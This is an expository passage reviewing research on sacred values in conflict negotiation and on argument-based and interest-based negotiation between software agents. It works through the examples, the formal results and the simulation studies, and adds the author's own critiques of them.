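*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a *sacred value* as one that a moral community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance", so its members refuse to compare it with ordinary goods. A *taboo trade-off* sets a sacred value against money or another ordinary good, while a *tragic trade-off* sets two sacred values against each other. In the paper's first experiment, politically active students judged everyday purchases, such as food and houses, and taboo ones, such as votes, organs and the right to adopt a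 child. Average outrage on a seven-point scale was 2.68 for everyday purchases and 4.48 for taboo ones, although libertarians hardly objected to either.

Their second experiment had 228 participants and concerned a hospital director. In the taboo version, he could pay $1 million for a liver transplant to save a boy, or spend the money on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he had one liver and had to choose which of two dying boys would receive it. Some participants read that he decided quickly, and others that he thought long and hard.

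| Average outrage at the director | Quick decision | Long deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| A life against money | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| A life against another life | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Thinking carefully made the director look wiser when he was choosing between two lives, but worse when he was weighing a life against money. So if a negotiator asks the other side to take time over a cash offer, that side's own supporters may condemn it for doing so. Tetlock and colleagues add that people who say something has infinite value may not act as if it does.

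In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod contrast research on American students who volunteer for studies with random surveys of people involved in a real conflict. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, ran experiments within such surveys of 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All the participants opposed compromise on the issues they were asked about, and some were *absolutists*, who ruled out a concession however much their people would gain from it. Absolutists made up 46% of the settlers on giving up part of the Land of Israel, and 54% of the students on Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return.

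Each participant responded at random to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. For settlers, one set of deals was:

- **Basic deal:** Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank, there are two states, and Israel takes in no refugees.
- **With a material offer:** The United States also pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years.
- **With a symbolic concession:** The Palestinians also give up any claim to their right of return, which is sacred to them.

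The material offer reduced opposition among people who were not absolutists, as a standard bargaining model would predict. Among absolutists, it increased anger and support for violence against the deal. The students showed the same pattern; their versions of the deal included $1,000 a year for every Palestinian family in return for giving up sovereignty over East Jerusalem. Absolutists among the refugees also reacted worse to deals with material benefits.

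Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. They cut the odds of intense anger and disgust among the students by about half, and the odds of intense support for violence among the settlers by three quarters. Greater confidence that the deal would work does not seem to explain the softer reaction, because the concessions did not increase that confidence. The basic deal for settlers already kept refugees out of Israel, so the Palestinians' concession gave Israel little practical benefit.

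The researchers measured feelings about imaginary deals and predictions of violence, not responses to real offers. They assigned the deals at random but not the absolutism, so some other difference between absolutists and the other participants may explain their different reactions. In an article for the Library of Social Science (2018), Scott Atran reports that material offers can also backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. Atran, Ginges and their colleague Douglas Medin did that work, so it is not an independent replication.

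Sacred values do not rule out agreement between Israelis and Palestinians. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* reports how representative samples of both groups evaluated possible peace agreements. Of 256 potential deals, both groups valued 55 above the status quo. The most popular included freedom of movement, access to holy sites for everyone, prisoner releases and recognition of Israel as a nation state for the Jewish people. Both groups generally rated such deals above those creating a Palestinian state with territorial gains. These valuations are for each population as a whole, so absolutists on either side might still reject all 55.

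## Why can revealing goals make new deals possible?

The tenant thought of closing his terrace at ten because he knew the landlord was worried about the residents' sleep. If he had known only that the landlord wanted the café shut by ten, he could have proposed eleven or offered more rent, but he would have had no reason to think about the terrace. Researchers studying interest-based negotiation have tried to work out what such knowledge adds to an exchange of offers.

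In *Bargaining and Argument-based Negotiation*, Rahwan, Sonenberg and McBurney describe the limit of bargaining by offers alone. An agent finds a deal acceptable if it regards the deal as at least as good as acting on its own. Two agents can use offers to find out which deals are acceptable to both, but an offer gives neither of them a reason to change its mind about what is acceptable. If no deal is acceptable to both, the talks fail however skilfully the agents bargain. Even if some deals are, the agents will miss the best one if either of them has misjudged it. To make such a deal possible, somebody has to change an agent's beliefs about what the deal would do for it.

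### Challenging a goal

The 2003 paper by Rahwan and colleagues proposed that programs do this by discussing goals. In their account, a goal rests on beliefs that justify it, on the means of achieving it and on the larger goals it serves. The other side can challenge any of these. Their example is an academic who wants to go to Sydney to present a paper at a conference, and they list eight kinds of challenge:

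| Target | Possible challenge |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | The organisers have cancelled the conference. |
| | A conference does not justify the trip. |
| | The conference is also a reason to stay and help students with their talks. |
| Means | There is no money for a ticket. |
| | A ticket and a room are not enough to get there. |
| | The ticket would use up the money for the conference proceedings. |
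| Larger goal | Going to Sydney does not help with presenting the paper. |
| | The academic could present the paper in Perth instead. |

The suggestion of Perth is the most promising for a negotiator, because it offers the academic a substitute. It also shows how arguing about goals differs from arguing about facts. The academic may drop the Sydney trip without having been wrong about Sydney, because Perth serves the same purpose for less money. Similarly, a traveller who wants a cheap flight with good service can have the same reasons for choosing Emirates as for choosing Qantas. Two goals with the same support are alternatives, whereas there would be a flaw in the reasoning if the same evidence supported two contradictory beliefs.

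Rahwan and colleagues wrote the conversation between the station wagon's buyer and seller as a sequence of moves that a program could make. In this version, the seller turns down $10,000 for the wagon, asks what the buyer needs it for, learns that he wants a big car, and sells him a sedan for $10,000.

The seller could also ask why the buyer wants a big car. He mentions his large family. She can hardly dispute its size, so she replies that he is young and that young people have reason to prefer smaller cars. Either strategy might sell him a sedan, but the second requires him to give up the space he wanted, while the first still provides it if she is right about sedans.

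An agent can also ask why the other side rejected an offer. Van Veenen and Prakken, in *A Protocol for Arguing about Rejections in Negotiation*, point to two advantages of asking. The agent who made the offer can take the reason into account in its next offer, and if the reason is a bad one, the agents can discuss it and perhaps correct it.

### What a deal is worth to someone with goals

*A formal analysis of interest-based negotiation* (Rahwan, Pasquier and colleagues, 2009) compares the deals that agents can reach with and without such questions. In its model, two agents trade resources and money, and they want the resources to achieve their goals.

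Suppose Nadia has some timber and her neighbour Tom has a pile of bricks. Nadia would like to cook outdoors. A *plan* for this goal is a tree with the goal at the top, subgoals below it and resources at the ends of the branches:

- Cook outdoors (goal)
  - Have a barbecue (subgoal)
    - Bricks (resource)
    - Mortar (resource)
  - Charcoal (resource)

She has everything she needs for the barbecue except the bricks. She also has a plan to grow vegetables, which uses the timber for a raised bed. The utility of a plan is the value of what it achieves minus the cost of carrying it out. Say the barbecue plan is worth $55 to her and the vegetable plan $44.

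An *allocation* specifies who holds which resources. Its utility for an agent depends on what the agent can achieve with its share, using the plans it knows. The current allocation is worth $44 to Nadia because she can grow vegetables. If she had the bricks instead of the timber, her share would be worth $55.

A deal changes the current allocation, Λ, into a new one, Λ′, and may include a payment. The utility of a deal δ for an agent *i* is:

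u_i(δ) = u_i(Λ′) − u_i(Λ) − p_i

Here p_i is the amount that agent *i* pays, which is negative if the agent receives money. If Tom offers Nadia the bricks and $5 for her timber, the deal is worth 55 − 44 + 5 = $16 to her.

The bricks would be worth nothing to Nadia if she did not know how to build a barbecue. She would then want at least $44 in cash for the timber. Her valuation of the bricks therefore depends on both her goals and her knowledge, and a conversation can change her knowledge without changing her goals.

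### Adding questions to the offers

Under the plain bargaining protocol, the agents negotiate as follows:

1. One agent proposes a deal that nobody has proposed before.
2. The other agent accepts it, rejects it or makes a counter-proposal.
3. If the agent accepts, they carry out the deal. If it rejects the deal, the negotiation ends and both keep what they had. If it makes a counter-proposal, they swap roles and continue.

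Two extended protocols keep these moves and also let negotiators ask "why?" and suggest new plans. When Tom asks for the timber, Nadia can ask what he wants it for, and he can name his goal. If she knows another way to achieve that goal, she can suggest it. They can then go back to making offers.

When Tom answers, Nadia learns his goal, which may change what the deal is worth to her. He learns another way to achieve that goal from her suggestion, so he may want different resources. *Reframing* is the report's term for this combination, in which one agent asks for the goal behind a request and proposes another way to achieve it.

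### Finding out that both want the same thing

Suppose Nadia asks Tom why he wants the timber, and he says he needs it to mend the fence between their gardens. She wants the fence mended too, which is worth $40 to her. If Tom can mend it only with her timber, the deal is worth 55 + 40 − 44 + 5 = $56 to her instead of $16.

The fence is invented, but the amounts come from Rahwan and colleagues' example of a shared goal, where the plans are worth 40, 44 and 55 and the gains are 16 and 56. They give the payment as 5 in one place and 9 in another. Only 5 fits both gains, since a payment of 9 would raise them to 20 and 60.

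Nadia would have accepted Tom's offer without knowing about the fence, so his answer only shows her that the deal is better than she thought. But such an answer can also make a deal possible. If the barbecue were worth only $30 to her, the swap alone would leave her $9 worse off, because 30 − 44 + 5 = −9. Tom would have to pay at least $14 instead of $5 for her to accept, and the timber might not be worth that much to him. Once she counts the fence, she gains $31 from his original offer, without either of them making a concession.

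### Learning another way to reach a goal

In the fence example, the agents' plans stay the same. In *Agents that Reason and Negotiate by Arguing*, Parsons, Sierra and Jennings give an example in which one agent learns a new plan. Agent A wants to hang a picture and agent B wants to hang a mirror.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to hang | A picture | A mirror |
| Has | Picture, hammer, screw, screwdriver | Mirror, nail |
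| Knows how to hang | A picture with a hammer and nail; a mirror with a screw and screwdriver | A mirror with a hammer and nail |

There is only one nail, and each agent's plan needs it. They negotiate in three steps:

1. A asks for the nail and explains that it wants to hang a picture.
2. B refuses, because it needs the nail for its mirror.
3. A tells B that a screw and a screwdriver will also hold up a mirror, and that B can have A's. B agrees and hands over the nail.

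Both agents can now do what they wanted. If A had simply offered the screw and screwdriver for the nail, B would have had no reason to accept, because it knew of no use for them. A's explanation gives B a use for the screw and removes its need for the nail. B's explanation matters just as much, because if B had refused without mentioning the mirror, A would not have known that its knowledge about mirrors could help.

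Parsons and colleagues make this easy for the agents with two rules. An agent believes whatever another agent says it believes, and it gives away, on request, anything it does not intend to use. If A were wrong and the mirror too heavy for the screw, B would have given up its nail and still be unable to hang the mirror. B could inspect the wall first, and A could ask for something in return for the screw, but the deal would still depend on B learning the new plan.

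The station wagon buyer is in much the same position as B. He has only one plan for getting a big car, and the seller tells him about another. But unlike in B's case, the seller profits from the plan she suggests, so the buyer has more reason to check that his family fits into a sedan.

### Correcting a false belief

Sometimes an agent already knows of the better option but is wrong about it. In an example by Rahwan and colleagues, a buyer can have a Volvo or a Toyota for $10,000. He values safety at $18,000 and cheap spare parts at $12,000. He believes that only the Volvo is safe and only the Toyota has cheap parts. In fact, the Toyota does as well as the Volvo in safety tests.

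| Car | Worth of what it provides | Price | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo, as he sees it | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Toyota, as he sees it | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Toyota, in fact | 18 + 12 = 30 | 10 | 20 |

If the buyer and seller exchange only offers, he will try to buy the Volvo and miss the Toyota, which is worth 12 more to him. If she tells him about the safety tests, he will choose the Toyota. The correction only improves his deal, since he would have bought a car anyway. But suppose the seller had only Toyotas and he could get a utility of 5 by keeping his old car. Without the correction, he would expect a utility of only 2 from a Toyota and leave without buying one, although it would actually give him 20.

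In Rahwan and colleagues' example, the buyer next considers a Honda. He can't compare it with the other cars because he knows nothing about its safety or its parts. The seller tells him that it is safe, has cheap parts and costs $8,000. This gives it a utility of 18 + 12 − 8 = 22, so it overtakes the Toyota. But the seller would rather get rid of her old Toyotas, so she mentions a new $3,000 tax cut for locally made cars. Only the Toyota qualifies, and its utility rises to 23, above the Honda's.

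Rahwan and colleagues use these cases to distinguish several ways information can change what a deal is worth. The buyer learns that a familiar option has a different result than he expected (the Toyota is safe), what an unfamiliar option would do (the Honda), and that the world has changed (the tax cut). Information can also rule out a deal by showing that something a person was counting on does not work, as when a traveller learns that booking a ticket is not enough to get to Sydney.

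In these dialogues the seller corrects the buyer's beliefs about cars. Knowing his goals helps her choose what to tell him. If he says he wants a Volvo because it is safe, she can go straight to the safety tests, but if he says only that he wants a Volvo, she may spend the conversation on fuel consumption. Everything she says in the example is true and he ends up better off, but she mentions the tax cut because it helps her sell the Toyota. If a similar fact had favoured the Honda, she would have had a motive to leave it out.

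### What the propositions establish

The central result of Rahwan and colleagues' 2009 paper is that agents who can discuss their goals can still reach every deal they could reach by exchanging offers alone, and may be able to reach others. They keep the existing deals because the extended protocols contain all the moves of the plain one, so two agents who never ask "why?" can negotiate exactly as before. The examples of the fence and the mirror show how further deals can become reachable.

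Another proposition is that disclosing goals never lowers the utility of a deal. That utility is the worth of what the agent would hold after the deal minus the worth of what the agent holds now. An agent who learns of a shared goal or a new plan gains a way to benefit and loses none, so disclosure cannot lower the worth of what the agent would hold after the deal. But it can also raise the worth of what the agent holds now, and if that rises by more, the utility of the deal falls.

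Suppose Tom owns the timber. Nadia offers him $10 for it so that she can mend the fence, which is worth $40 to her. As far as she knows, nobody will mend it otherwise, so the deal is worth 40 − 0 − 10 = $30 to her. Then Tom tells her he will mend the fence himself with the same timber. She will now get the $40 benefit without a deal, so buying the timber is worth 40 − 40 − 10 = −$10 to her. His disclosure has lowered the utility of the deal by $40, so she withdraws her offer.

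The proposition therefore seems to need a further condition, that agents pursue the newly revealed goals only if they make the deal. The earlier example met this condition because Tom could mend the fence only with Nadia's timber. If he could have bought timber in a shop, Nadia would have had a mended fence with or without the swap, so the swap would have been worth $16 to her, as she first thought. The same applies to new plans. If B had found a spare screw and screwdriver in its own toolbox, A's advice would have made B less interested in trading with A.

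Asking about the fence saved Nadia $10, but Tom may regret answering. If he had kept quiet and sold her the timber, she would have mended the fence and he would have had the $10 as well. The results assume that agents tell the truth about their goals, but here Tom has a reason not to.

A deal is reachable if some sequence of moves would lead to it, but the agents may never make those moves. The Volvo buyer is satisfied with a utility of 8 and sees nothing to ask about. Agent A can suggest the screw only because it knows about hanging mirrors. A seller who asks about the wrong feature of the car, or who runs out of time, will not find the deal over the sedan. The propositions don't establish how often agents find the extra deals, which depends on what they know and how they choose their questions. Researchers have studied this with simulations.

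### Can talking make the outcome worse?

In *A formal analysis of the role of argumentation in negotiation dialogues*, Amgoud and Vesic (2012) conclude more broadly that exchanging arguments can improve the outcome of a negotiation but never make it worse. Their model covers arguments of any kind, about anything the agents might negotiate over. They describe *On the Benefits of Exploiting Underlying Goals in Argument-Based Negotiation* (Rahwan, Pasquier and colleagues, 2007), the conference version of the 2009 analysis, as the only earlier attempt to show that arguing is beneficial.

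In one example, two professors are hiring a research assistant. The first prefers Carla, and the second prefers John, who works on the second professor's research topic. The first professor points out that Carla has the better publication record and has recently done interesting work on that topic. The second did not know this and agrees to hire her. Without the argument, one professor would have had to give way, or they might have settled on a third candidate whom both ranked last, or hired nobody.

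Amgoud and Vesic call an offer an *ideal solution* if both agents would accept it after hearing all the arguments either has. They prove that if an ideal solution exists, some exchange of arguments leads both agents to accept it. If the agents start with no offer that both find acceptable, exchanging offers alone cannot make them both find the ideal solution acceptable, though they might settle on it by luck as a compromise.

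Rahwan and colleagues had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, proving that agents can be worse off after arguing. In their proof, two agents correctly prefer one deal but talk each other into preferring a worse one. This could happen if the seller convinced the buyer that an unsafe car was safe. Rahwan and colleagues mention deception, poor reasoning and lack of time as possible causes.

The two results are compatible because they use different standards to judge the outcome. Rahwan and colleagues judge a deal by what it is actually worth, whatever the agents believe, while Amgoud and Vesic compare it with what the agents would choose if they pooled their arguments, which may be false. If both professors wrongly believe that Carla wrote a certain paper, hiring her can still be the ideal solution by the second standard.

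Amgoud and Vesic also compare the best outcomes that agents can achieve with and without arguments, so their comparison doesn't rule out harm from a particular conversation that stops too soon. They describe a woman who prefers a house with two bathrooms until she learns that it uses a lot of energy. Suppose the seller has just insulated the house but doesn't say so. She then turns down a house she would have bought if she had heard about both the energy use and the insulation, or about neither.

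Amgoud and Vesic's claim also depends on how they judge a failed negotiation. Without an ideal solution, exchanging arguments can prevent an agreement that the agents would otherwise have reached. They don't count this as a worse outcome, because they think it is better to walk away than to accept a deal out of ignorance. That view is reasonable for the woman who avoids an expensive house, but the seller who lost a buyer might disagree. Anyone who measures success by the number of agreements could find that arguing makes things worse, and this would not contradict the theorems.

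Ignorance can also lead to agreements that nobody should want. In another of their examples, two agents who exchange only offers could compromise on an option that both would rank last if they heard each other's arguments, so both are better off without that agreement.

Finally, Amgoud and Vesic assume that both agents consider the same fixed list of offers throughout. They discuss a car buyer in Germany who learns from the seller that he could buy a Peugeot there, but their model does not cover such cases. It explains how an argument can make a known option acceptable, but not how Ruth and Omar came to discuss moving the piano into the hallway, because that option was not on the list when they started.

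### When goals conflict

In their propositions, Rahwan and colleagues also assume that the agents' goals do not conflict. Suppose Tom wants to buy Nadia's ladder. It is worth $30 to her and he offers $50, so she expects to gain $20. She asks what it is for, and he says he is going to cut down the tree in his garden. The tree screens her bedroom from the street, and she would pay $100 to keep it. If Tom can't get another ladder, selling him hers would leave her $80 worse off ($50 − $30 − $100 = −$80). His answer prevents a deal they would have made if they had exchanged only offers.

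Rahwan and colleagues still see a benefit in finding out about such a conflict early. Nadia would otherwise have sold the ladder and lost the tree, and now she has time to look for an alternative. If she asks why Tom wants to cut down the tree, he may say that it makes his kitchen dark. Removing a few lower branches might let in enough light and still leave her bedroom screened. In that case, her goal conflicts only with Tom's plan to cut down the tree, not with his wish for more light.

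If Tom can get enough light in the kitchen only by removing the whole tree, his goal conflicts with Nadia's, but they may still be able to make a deal. Suppose the extra light is worth $60 to Tom. Nadia could pay him $80 to leave the tree standing, and both would be better off than if he cut it down. They started by discussing the price of a ladder and have found a more important issue. If the light is worth $150 to him, she won't be willing to pay enough to save the tree.

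Her refusal to sell protects the tree only if Tom has no other way to cut it down. If he can borrow a ladder from his brother, she will lose the tree whether she sells or not. Selling would then still be worth $20 to her because, as with the shared fence, she should count only what the deal changes.

Some conflicts rule out any cooperative deal. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, study agents who each want to bring the world into a certain state and can share the work. If no state satisfies both agents' goals, no deal can achieve both. A deal can also be impossible when the goals are compatible. Suppose Nadia wants a pond and Tom wants a level lawn on a plot they share. Either could get their wish alone for $100, but having both requires a retaining wall and costs $800 in total. However they split the bill, at least one of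 them pays more than $100, so no joint plan is individually rational. Zlotkin and Rosenschein show that a deal exists exactly when some joint plan achieves both goals and leaves neither agent paying more than it would have spent alone.

Asking about goals can create a deal over the pond and the lawn only if somebody knows a cheaper way to have both. Asking can save Nadia and Tom weeks of bargaining over how to divide the cost of the wall. This helps both of them, whereas the news about the tree helped Nadia but lost Tom a ladder.

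Rahwan and colleagues acknowledged in their 2003 paper that agents can often improve a deal by sharing their motives, but may also gain an advantage by hiding them. Agents who already know their options and what each is worth have less to learn from a discussion, so they have less reason to risk sharing. Rahwan and colleagues recommended sharing in some situations where agents have incomplete information. Tom's information was complete enough for his purpose. He knew what he wanted the ladder for, and he could have had it for $50 if he had not answered the question.

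## What do simulations of goal-sharing agents show?

Rahwan and colleagues proved that questions about goals can make extra deals reachable, but they did not show how often agents find those deals. Pasquier, Hollands and colleagues (2010) tried to measure this in *An empirical study of interest-based negotiation* by having pairs of programs negotiate the same random problems with and without reframing.

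### From a car to a flight

In their opening example, a customer wants to rent a car for four days and will pay at most $250. The seller asks $400 and won't go below $300, so if they exchange only offers, the talks fail. In another version, the seller asks why he needs the car. He says he wants to drive to Sydney for a conference, and she tells him flying would be cheaper. He hadn't known this and buys a ticket for $250. She makes $100 on the ticket, as much as she would have made on the car at her opening price.

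### How the programs bargain and ask

The agents in the simulations trade resources and money. Each has a goal and several plans for achieving it. Each agent starts with the plan it thinks is cheapest and asks the other agent for the resources it lacks.

An agent's valuation of a resource is also its reservation price. A buyer's first offer is a fixed percentage below its valuation, and a seller's is the same percentage above. Each later offer is halfway between the agent's own last offer and the other side's. For example, in a version of the car dialogue where a deal is possible, the seller asks $350 and the customer offers $200. The seller then comes down to $275, and the customer accepts. An agent repeats its last offer if the halfway point would leave it worse off than no deal or cost more money than it has. If neither agent can change its offer, the bargaining fails.

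An agent that can only bargain then drops its plan and tries the next cheapest. Agents that can reframe discuss their goals first:

1. One agent asks why the other wants the resources.
2. The other names the goal they serve, going up one level in its plan.
3. The first agent works out all the plans for that goal. If it thinks any are cheaper than the one the other agent chose, it suggests whichever of these would earn it the most.
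4. If it finds none, it can ask about the next goal up.

Pasquier and colleagues had the agents bargain before asking about goals because revealing a goal early could hurt the buyer. If the seller made more money on flights and knew from the start that the buyer only needed to get to Sydney, she could pretend to have no cars.

An agent that receives a suggestion believes it and changes its valuations to match. In one of the paper's examples, an agent expects its own plan to cost 400 and another plan to cost 550. When it hears that the second is cheaper, it raises the first estimate to 476 and lowers the second to 475. It then reconsiders all its plans, including any it had dropped.

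### Results in three settings

Each resource was worth between 50 and 500 to its owner. The other agent misjudged this amount by a fixed percentage, which Pasquier and colleagues varied from −70% to +70% in steps of 5%. The 29 possible errors for each agent gave 841 combinations. For each combination, they generated 100 random problems, with 32 resources and four plans per agent, and ran every problem with and without reframing. That made 168,200 negotiations, and they repeated the experiment in three settings.

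The table shows how much reframing changed the results on average. The savings and gains are in the same units as the valuations.

| Setting | Agent | Extra goals achieved per 100 negotiations | Saving on the plan | Extra gain from the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer, one seller | Buyer | 2.2 | 13.2 | 12.2 |
| | Seller | (has no goal) | (has no plan) | 10.1 |
| Both have goals, one gives advice | Agent receiving advice | 4.2 | 19.7 | 10.9 |
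| | Agent giving advice | 0.2 | 3.7 | 10.9 |
| Both have goals, both give advice | Both together | 8.1 | 67.6 | 16.1 |

With one buyer and one seller, reframing never made either agent worse off. If the buyer undervalued the seller's goods, plain bargaining never led to a deal, and the buyer achieved its goal only if it already owned everything one of its plans needed. With reframing, it achieved its goal in 4.3 more negotiations per 100. The paper reports 13.4 for cases where the seller also undervalued the buyer's resources. These cases make up about half of the total, so if reframing never did harm, the overall figure should be at least 6.7, which means one of the two reported figures is probably wrong.

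Reframing made no difference when the buyer overvalued the goods. Plain bargaining then always produced a deal if the buyer needed one, so the agents never discussed their goals. Such a buyer may pay far more than the seller's lowest price without being told about a cheaper plan.

When both agents had goals and both could give advice, on average they achieved 8.1 more goals in total, or about four each, and made better deals. Pasquier and colleagues report that all the differences from zero are highly significant, but each average is based on more than 20,000 comparisons, so even a tiny difference would be statistically significant.

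Reframing also takes more messages. A bigger problem is the time needed to list all the plans, because their number grows exponentially. Agents that only bargain have to list their own plans too.

### When good advice costs the adviser its goal

When only one agent could give advice, that agent sometimes did worse than with plain bargaining. It achieved 1.8 fewer goals per 100 negotiations when it overvalued the other side's resources and the other side undervalued its own. The agent receiving advice reconsidered all its plans each time, while the adviser dropped one of its own after every failure. The adviser could therefore run out of plans first, in which case it gave up its goal and spent the rest of the negotiation as a seller. Pasquier and colleagues regard this as a flaw in how they programmed the agents, and suggest that an agent could keep its last plan.

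A similar problem can arise when both agents can give advice. In an example from the paper, each agent has three plans, and they can make a deal only if both are on their third. Agent B advises agent A to try its third plan after the first failure.

| Attempt | Bargaining only | With B's advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A's first plan, B's first: no deal | A's first plan, B's first: no deal |
| 2 | A's second, B's second: no deal | A's third, B's second: no deal |
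| 3 | A's third, B's third: deal | A's first, B's third: no deal |
| 4 | | A's second, B has none left: no deal |

The advice changes the order in which A tries its plans, so the two third plans are never tried together. Pasquier and colleagues say such cases are rare.

Advice can also form a loop. B might suggest A's third plan because it would earn B the most, then suggest the second because B thinks it is even cheaper. Each suggestion changes A's estimates, and A's first plan may end up looking cheapest again. The programs detect these loops and return to plain bargaining.

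### What the simulation builds in

Plain bargaining has little chance of producing a deal in this experiment. A buyer that undervalues everything the seller owns will never pay the lowest price the seller will accept. The agents learn nothing about prices from each other's offers, so only advice can correct the error. A real customer who heard that $300 was the seller's last offer might conclude that cars cost more than he had thought, or check the price of a flight himself.

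The simulation also leaves out much of what agents can learn from each other's goals. Both agents already know every plan for every goal, so neither can learn a new plan, as the agent with the mirror did when it heard about the screw. Their goals also never overlap or conflict, so they can't discover that they both want the same fence mended, or that selling a ladder will mean losing a tree. The experiment tests only whether agents do better when they correct each other's beliefs about cost.

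Even these corrections work differently from the one in the car dialogue. In the simulations, the amount an agent expects to pay for a resource is also the most it will pay. Advice therefore lowers its limit for the resources in the suggested plan and raises its limit for those in the original plan. If the buyer already undervalued all the seller's goods, the suggested ones are now even harder for it to buy, and a deal becomes possible only over goods whose estimates have risen. If the car example worked this way, the customer would hear that flights are cheap, decide that cars must be more expensive than he had thought, and agree to pay more for a car.

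The advice is honest but may be wrong, because the adviser also misjudges the other side's resources. The buyer gained most when the seller undervalued what the buyer owned. The seller then preferred plans that used the buyer's resources, while the buyer preferred plans that used the seller's, so they disagreed more often and the seller made more suggestions. Since the agents measure their gains by their own valuations, which the advice changes, some of the buyer's apparent gain may come from the change itself. The seller's gain is more reliable, because agents never change the valuations of resources they own.

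Pasquier and colleagues argue that the extra goals do not depend on their bargaining strategy, because no strategy can find a deal when the price ranges don't overlap. The argument holds for the failures in plain bargaining, but the number of those failures that reframing can turn into deals depends on how agents revise their valuations after receiving advice, and the paper tested only one revision rule.

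### Arguments that rule out deals

Agents can save time by giving reasons even if they say nothing about their goals. Först, Rettinger and Nickles tested this in *Argumentation- vs. Proposal-based Negotiation* with a game in which two players make products from black and white resources. Each player has a queue of random resources and must put the ones at the front into production every round. A product needs several resources of one colour in a row, and a resource of the wrong colour spoils it. Players can trade resources to get longer runs of the same colour.

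In one version, the agents could only make, accept and reject offers. In another, they could also explain what was wrong with an offer. For example, an agent could say that it had only four white resources and so couldn't give six, or that it didn't want four whites in any deal. The other agent then ruled out every deal with the rejected term. After ten steps, agents that argued had ruled out more than 80% of their initial deals, compared with less than 20% for agents that didn't.

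| | Offers only | Offers and arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements in 100 rounds | 66 | 79 |
| Average number of steps | 76 | 39 |
| Average number of statements about who gives what | 113 | 44 |

The agents that argued also earned more in the game. Whether or not they argued, agents did worse than in a third version, where they told a mediator everything and it calculated the best deal for them.

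None of the arguments made a deal worth more to anyone. An agent that refuses four whites doesn't say what it is trying to make, so the other agent cannot suggest a different way to make it. The arguments helped the agents search a list of deals that the plain bargainers also had. Those bargainers learned from a rejection only that one deal was unacceptable, whereas a better program might have detected that the other side kept refusing whites. Först and colleagues also ran only ten games of ten rounds with each method, a much smaller test than Pasquier and colleagues'.

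### Arguing about obligations

Negotiators may also disagree about what they owe each other. Karunatillake, Jennings and colleagues (2009), in *Dialogue Games that Agents Play within a Society*, simulated 30 agents who each had 20 to 30 jobs to do and could pay others to help. The agents had roles, such as student or supervisor, that obliged them to help agents in certain other roles or pay a penalty. An agent that knew about these obligations could get help more cheaply, because the other agent would have to pay the penalty if it refused.

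In the simulations, some of the roles were hidden from the agents. An agent might then receive a smaller penalty payment than it expected because the other agent didn't know about an obligation. In one version of the simulation, the agent accepted the payment, and in the other it asked why the payment was low and corrected the mistake. Arguing in this way usually increased the agents' total earnings. It made no difference when the agents knew all the roles, because there was nothing to correct, or when they knew none, because no agent noticed that a payment was too small.

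Arguing also reduced the number of messages. With half of the information missing, agents that argued sent an average of 294,322 negotiation messages, compared with 335,424 for agents that didn't. The arguments themselves added only a few hundred messages. Once an agent had corrected a mistake, it could use the corrected information in all its later negotiations. Two strangers making a single deal would not get this benefit.

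Arguing became less useful as the number of roles in the society increased, since an agent that didn't know about one obligation could usually rely on another. With many roles, arguing made a significant difference only when the agents lacked about 80% or 90% of the information.

Agents that asked why after the first refusal earned about as much as those that waited until the last refusal, but used fewer messages. If the other agent had refused because it lacked the skill for the job, there was no point in raising the offer. If it had refused because of the price, it would reveal the amount it would accept. This saves time if everyone is honest, but few human sellers would answer so freely.

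Agents in Karunatillake and colleagues' simulations could not lie, but in one version they could keep quiet about a role if its obligations would cost them more than its rights were worth. Total earnings fell slightly and the number of messages rose. The results are for the whole society, so they don't show whether an individual agent would gain by keeping quiet while the others were open.

The share of jobs completed rose most, from 61.5% to as much as 71.9%, when agents could negotiate the obligations themselves. An agent that couldn't afford another's help could give up a right it needed less in return for a stronger claim to the help it wanted. This is a form of logrolling in which penalties become new issues to trade.

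### Agents with different values

Black and Bentley (2011), in *An empirical study of a deliberation dialogue system*, simulated value-based argumentation between two agents who shared a goal but ranked values differently. The agents had to agree on an action, and each started with half of the arguments. They took turns putting forward arguments for or against actions until both agreed to one or neither had anything to add. For comparison, the researchers checked whether any action was already acceptable to both agents before they exchanged arguments.

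Across 1.8 million runs, the agents agreed on an action less than half the time when they didn't exchange arguments. With arguments, they agreed in up to 90% of runs, depending on how many actions, values and arguments there were. Black and Bentley also scored each outcome by whether the agents would still accept it after hearing all the arguments. The method without arguments scored higher in fewer than 3% of runs. When there were only two actions to choose from, the two methods tied more often than the method with arguments won.

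Agents can still reach a poor agreement if they stop too soon. When the problem contained more than about 80% of all possible arguments, agreements reached by either method were likely to be ones that neither agent would have accepted after hearing every argument. With only two values, the threshold was about 95%.

The comparison method is weak, because the agents can't make offers or move to a second choice. Black and Bentley call the method simple and plan to test the dialogue against better methods of group decision-making. They also doubt whether their random problems resemble real ones, in which arguments against an action may be less common than arguments for it.

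Two other studies from 2012 had similar results. In *Testing the Benefits of Structured Argumentation in Multi-Agent Deliberation Dialogues*, Kok, Meyer and colleagues found that agents with goals made decisions more effectively when they argued, this time with arguments built from premises and rules. *On the benefits of argumentation schemes in deliberative dialogues* reports that agents resolved conflicts more effectively when they shared information about their plans, goals and norms.

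In most of these simulations, the programmers decided in advance how an agent would use what it learned. Pasquier and colleagues' agents always revised their valuations to fit the advice, and Först and colleagues' agents always ruled out the deals that an argument excluded. Agents built on language models have to work out how to use such information themselves, and *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that knowing the other side's preferences did not reliably get these agents better deals.

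## What happens when people share their reasons?

Rahwan and Pasquier, who had analysed and simulated agents that share their goals, also helped to test the idea on people. *The Effects of Goal Revelation on Computer-Mediated Negotiation* (Gal, D'souza and colleagues, 2009) compared two versions of a board game called Colored Trails. Players could ask about each other's goals in one version but could only make offers in the other.

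### A board game with hidden goals

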